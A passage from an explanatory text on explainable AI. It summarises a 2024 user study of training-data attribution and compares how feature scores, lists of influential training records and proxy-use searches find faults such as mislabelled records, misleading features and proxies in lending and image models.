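*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of what people would want from record-based explanations. The researchers first interviewed ten people who used or built machine-learning systems at work, in fields such as health care and self-driving cars. None of them had heard of the method. Those who only used a system had little interest in its training data, or no time to look at it. The developers were more interested because they spent much of their time fixing data problems such as missing values, wrong labels, outdated records and numbers in the wrong units.

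Nguyen and colleagues then surveyed 31 people who had developed models. Each participant tried to explain one error by a bird-identification app and one by a credit-scoring app, using a tool that listed influential training records. They could choose what "influential" meant:

| What the tool measured | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| The effect of giving a record ten times the weight | 39% |
| The effect of removing it | 38% |
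| The effect of changing its label | 23% |

Most research on record-based explanations measures the effect of removing training records, but the survey found no significant preference for this approach. Participants chose based on what they suspected was wrong. Someone who thought the training images were too alike wanted to add more varied ones, and removing records wouldn't help with that.

The clearest result was that people wanted to see several records at once. In 64% of cases they asked for ten, the most the tool allowed, so some might have wanted more. Nobody asked for fewer than three. They said a group gave them a better idea of what had gone wrong, though it had to be small enough to look through. Some also wanted to group similar errors, because a single mistake might be part of a larger problem.

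Gopher comes close to what these developers described, since it looks for the cause of many decisions and returns a group of training records with a short description. Participants also wanted to know whether fixing one error would make the model worse elsewhere. Gopher favours smaller groups, on the assumption that deleting fewer records does less damage, but it doesn't directly measure the loss of accuracy.

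### Do people understand source-based explanations?

Datta and colleagues themselves judged the witnesses from the search for proxy use, and Lee and colleagues themselves traced the errors in their extracted programs. These results show what specialists can find by studying a program, but not how well a compliance team would do. Researchers could test whether a witness helps auditors by giving it to one group and not another, then comparing how well the two groups judge the program.

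The argument about the alien also applies to witnesses. An auditor who knows nothing about lending can't tell whether the loan program's address check is justified. She may also be tempted to accept a plausible excuse, as some participants in the 2023 experiment accepted wrong predictions because LIME's scores seemed reasonable.

### Which faults can each kind locate?

Suppose a clerk mistakenly recorded three of the four refusals in the applicant's leaf, for people the lender had actually approved. The tree would have refused the applicant because of the clerk's errors. Her feature scores and the text of the program would be the same if those refusals were real, so only a list of training records would lead a developer to the mistake. Koh and Liang also used influence functions to look for mislabelled records. But in this leaf, a check for unusual labels would pick out the one approval,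 which is correct. The developer would have to compare all five records with the original files.

Feature scores are the quickest way to find a misleading input feature, because they need only the model and the case. If the model that confused fish with dogs responded strongly to the people in the photographs, a picture of the scores could show it. Some participants in the 2023 experiment distrusted predictions when LIME gave a large weight to gender. But they were judging people's incomes, and most of us have some idea of what should matter there. A misleading feature is harder to spot in an unfamiliar task. Once someone has found the feature, influential training records can help explain how the model came to rely on it and what to change in the training data. For the dog and fish model, a developer could add photographs of fish with people.

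**A proxy inside the computation.** The search for proxy use can find this fault and locate the part of the program to change. The refused applicant's feature scores and the records in her leaf don't reveal it, because they leave out her ethnicity. The search needs data on applicants' ethnicity, and with the same data a developer could use a method like Gopher to look for the past cases that taught the model to make the comparison, then check those cases. If the developer repairs only the program and later retrains the model on the same cases, the proxy may come back.

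A list of training records can't include people whose cases the lender never collected, but it can hint that such people are missing. In Koh and Liang's hospital experiment, for example, the records of only four children dominated the prediction for another child. A developer who saw that list would have good reason to collect more records of children before changing anything else.
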